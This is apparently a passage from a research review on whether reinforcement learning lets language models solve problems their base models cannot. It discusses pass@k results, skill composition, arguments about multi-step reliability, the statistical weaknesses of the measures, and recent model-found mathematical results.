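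*AuXSpec* found a much larger gain on a specialised task, writing formal descriptions of what a program should do. A supervised model with 27 billion parameters solved 85.7% of the problems with 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 88.2% with eight attempts and 96.3% with 256. It solved 33 problems that it had not solved before and failed on one that it had. The comparison is with the supervised model, so it measures what reinforcement learning added to supervised training.

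Trained models also seem to exceed their base models on tasks that take several turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents kept their lead over their base models as the number of attempts grew. This held for three training algorithms and several models, on tasks that included a navigation game and multi-turn programming. Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might take models beyond their priors.

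Training on a small number of a teacher's solutions can also raise the limit on what a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. In each of three rounds, they trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and then applied GRPO to a wider set. Across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher supplied some of the missing reasoning, so the gain is not evidence that a model can find it from reward alone.

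### New combinations of known skills

A model might also go beyond its base by combining skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented functions that transform strings of letters. They first taught a model to predict each function's output, then hid the definitions and trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another.

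The model learned to handle new combinations of functions, including chains longer than any it had practised. The skill also carried over to a number puzzle whose basic operations the model already knew. According to a blog summary with the same title, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), practice on single functions was not enough, and supervised training on the model's own correct answers did not produce the same generalisation. With many attempts, the base model caught up with the trained model on single functions and, to a lesser extent, on pairs, but the trained model stayed well ahead on chains of three or more.

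In a post about their work, Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier tests found no new skills because they used tasks the base model already did well on when given several attempts. That criticism applies to much of the mathematics in Yue and colleagues' tests. The base model could solve 96% of MATH-500 problems in 256 attempts, which left trained models little room to do better.

Other experiments disagree about what a model needs before it can combine skills:

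- *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) supports Yuan and colleagues. A small Llama model that first learned the separate skills and then trained by reinforcement learning solved 36.9% of unfamiliar combinations. Supervised training on combined problems gave 10.5%.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended chains of calculations from two parts to as many as five, but only if the earlier supervised data already contained some two-part chains. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model knew the separate skills.
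- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills separately. They often exceeded 69% on each skill but usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise recommends training on combined tasks, which also improves the separate skills.

Much of the disagreement concerns what the training problems contained. Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for combining functions, whereas *OMEGA* excluded combined problems from training. *Select and Improve* is harder to reconcile with the positive results, because it did reward combinations. Its unseeded model may have started with too low a success rate on chains of three to five parts, while Yuan and colleagues began with chains of two.

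*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examines the structure of solutions to a puzzle in which a model combines numbers to reach a target. Through reinforcement learning, the model learned to use arrangements of operations absent from training, and it learned balanced arrangements before lopsided ones. Pass@k does not reveal such changes because it measures only correctness.

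Entirely new methods are much harder to learn. *OMEGA* found accuracy close to zero on most problems that required a strategy different from the ones used in training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate moving objects. The model's success rate jumped after about 200 training steps, and it could combine what it had learned. It still almost always failed on qualitatively new kinds of motion.

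### Many steps in a row

Some critics of the ceiling view argue that making existing steps more reliable can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model will complete the task 82% of the time. The base model needs too many attempts to be useful for this task, so in practice the trained model can do something new.

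The policy would almost never earn a reward on the 20-step task itself, but it could practise the steps on shorter tasks first.

This argument also applies to gains in multi-turn tasks and long chains, where training may seem to add a new ability when it has only sharpened choices the base model already made. If a task requires 20 choices and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is about 0.03%. A lasting lead at large $k$ is therefore compatible with sharpening at every step.

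Defenders of the ceiling view reply that the limit still applies to individual steps. Suppose 19 of a task's 20 steps each succeed half the time, but the other succeeds once in a billion attempts. Making the 19 steps perfect still leaves a success rate of one in a billion. On this view, reinforcement learning can greatly extend the length of the tasks a model completes, but not the kinds of step it can take. The failures on qualitatively new problems in *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* are consistent with this view.

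The reply assumes that training leaves the rare step as rare as before, but Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest otherwise. In those experiments, training on other positions sometimes made an unlikely correct move the policy's first choice. Each round of training also changes what the policy samples next. ProRL's mixed results from a long training run do not settle how far this can continue.

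### Weaknesses of the measure

With many attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform guesser would have a 23% chance of finding the answer within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns about such lucky successes when the set of possible answers is small. They probably help the base model more, because its answers vary more. In 16 attempts at an AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model gave 9.4 different answers on average, and their trained model gave 8.0.

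Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. The base model also caught up on programming tasks, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Luck therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, although it could shift the point where the curves cross.

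Small tests and limited samples make these measurements noisy. *What Broke & Why* concludes that reinforcement learning does not expand a model's abilities, partly because Qwen3-14B's pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after training. On a test of 30 problems, that would be a difference of one problem. Two runs of the same model can also solve different problems by chance. If the model solves a problem in one of every 8,192 attempts on average, and each run makes 8,192 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the second run will solve it and the same chance that only the first will. Such noise produces about as many gains as losses, so it cannot account for ProRL's 175 losses against 48 gains.

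Perplexity, another measure in this debate, is how unpredictable a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's responses had low perplexity under their base model, and concluded that the base model could have written them. But they tested only two problems, and an average can hide a few unlikely tokens. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a probability of 0.001 instead of nearly 1, the perplexity rises by only 0.7%. Such tokens may be important, since Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a small share of the tokens accounts for most of the gain from training.

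A low pass@k can also reflect less variety rather than less skill. At 256 attempts, Zhang and colleagues' trained model solved 61.4% of the AIME problems and the base model 61.6%. Combined, the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model alone, though the lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices were evidently useful even though, on its own, it solved no more problems than the base model. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as varied as the base model's by sampling more randomly, but this recovered only part of the loss in pass@k.

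The ceiling may also come from training that is too short or too narrow. Yue and colleagues' longest run took 450 steps of 128 problems each, or about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems. That much repetition could make a policy settle on a few methods. More training on the same problems lowered pass@256, so any remedy would have to come from more varied problems or a different algorithm. ProRL used more varied tasks, but the problems its model could no longer solve still outnumbered the ones it could newly solve.

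Repeated failure on a problem only sets an upper limit on a model's success rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% after 256 failures, or one in 2,700 after 8,192. With unlimited attempts, even a random network would solve every problem, so a claim that training has or has not exceeded the base model has to specify a number of attempts.

### Open problems in mathematics

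In 2026, models trained with reinforcement learning settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In October, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In December, Anthropic published a counterexample, found by one of its models, that settled the invariant subspace problem in the theory of linear operators.

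These results show that a trained model can go beyond what people already know. It can do more than repeat or recombine finished solutions from its pretraining text, because no solution to these problems existed. If sharpening produced the proofs, it is more than a minor improvement.

The results do not rule out the possibility that trained models are limited to the kinds of steps their base models can already take. If a proof takes 500 steps and a base model gets each one right 98% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 24,000 attempts. Training could make success much more likely without teaching the model any new kind of step. The systems also benefited from larger pretrained models and a great deal of computation, so their success cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. A direct test would give the systems' base models the same problems and tools, with many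 attempts at each problem.

### Human preferences

The trained models in these pass@k comparisons learned mainly from checked answers. Pass@k needs a clear test of success, which a request for advice or a short story does not have. Karan and Du came closest to measuring preferences when they tried their sampling method on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general requests, with GPT-4-turbo judging each response against another model's. Their method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.1 to 8.6, while the version trained with GRPO scored 7.6. But that version had trained on mathematics, the judge was a language model, and each system gave only one response per request, so the result does not show whether training on human preferences takes a model beyond what its base model can do.

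Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of InstructGPT with a carefully prompted GPT-3 involved human feedback, but it did not measure how many attempts GPT-3 would have needed to match InstructGPT.

In a closer equivalent of pass@k, people would pick the best of $k$ responses from the base model and compare it with one from the trained model. Picking the best of 256 responses takes 255 comparisons, so a test with 100 prompts would need about 25,500, five times as many as Ziegler and colleagues used to train GPT-2. A reward model could pick the best response with less human labor, but the more responses it had to choose from, the more it would select those whose quality it overestimates.
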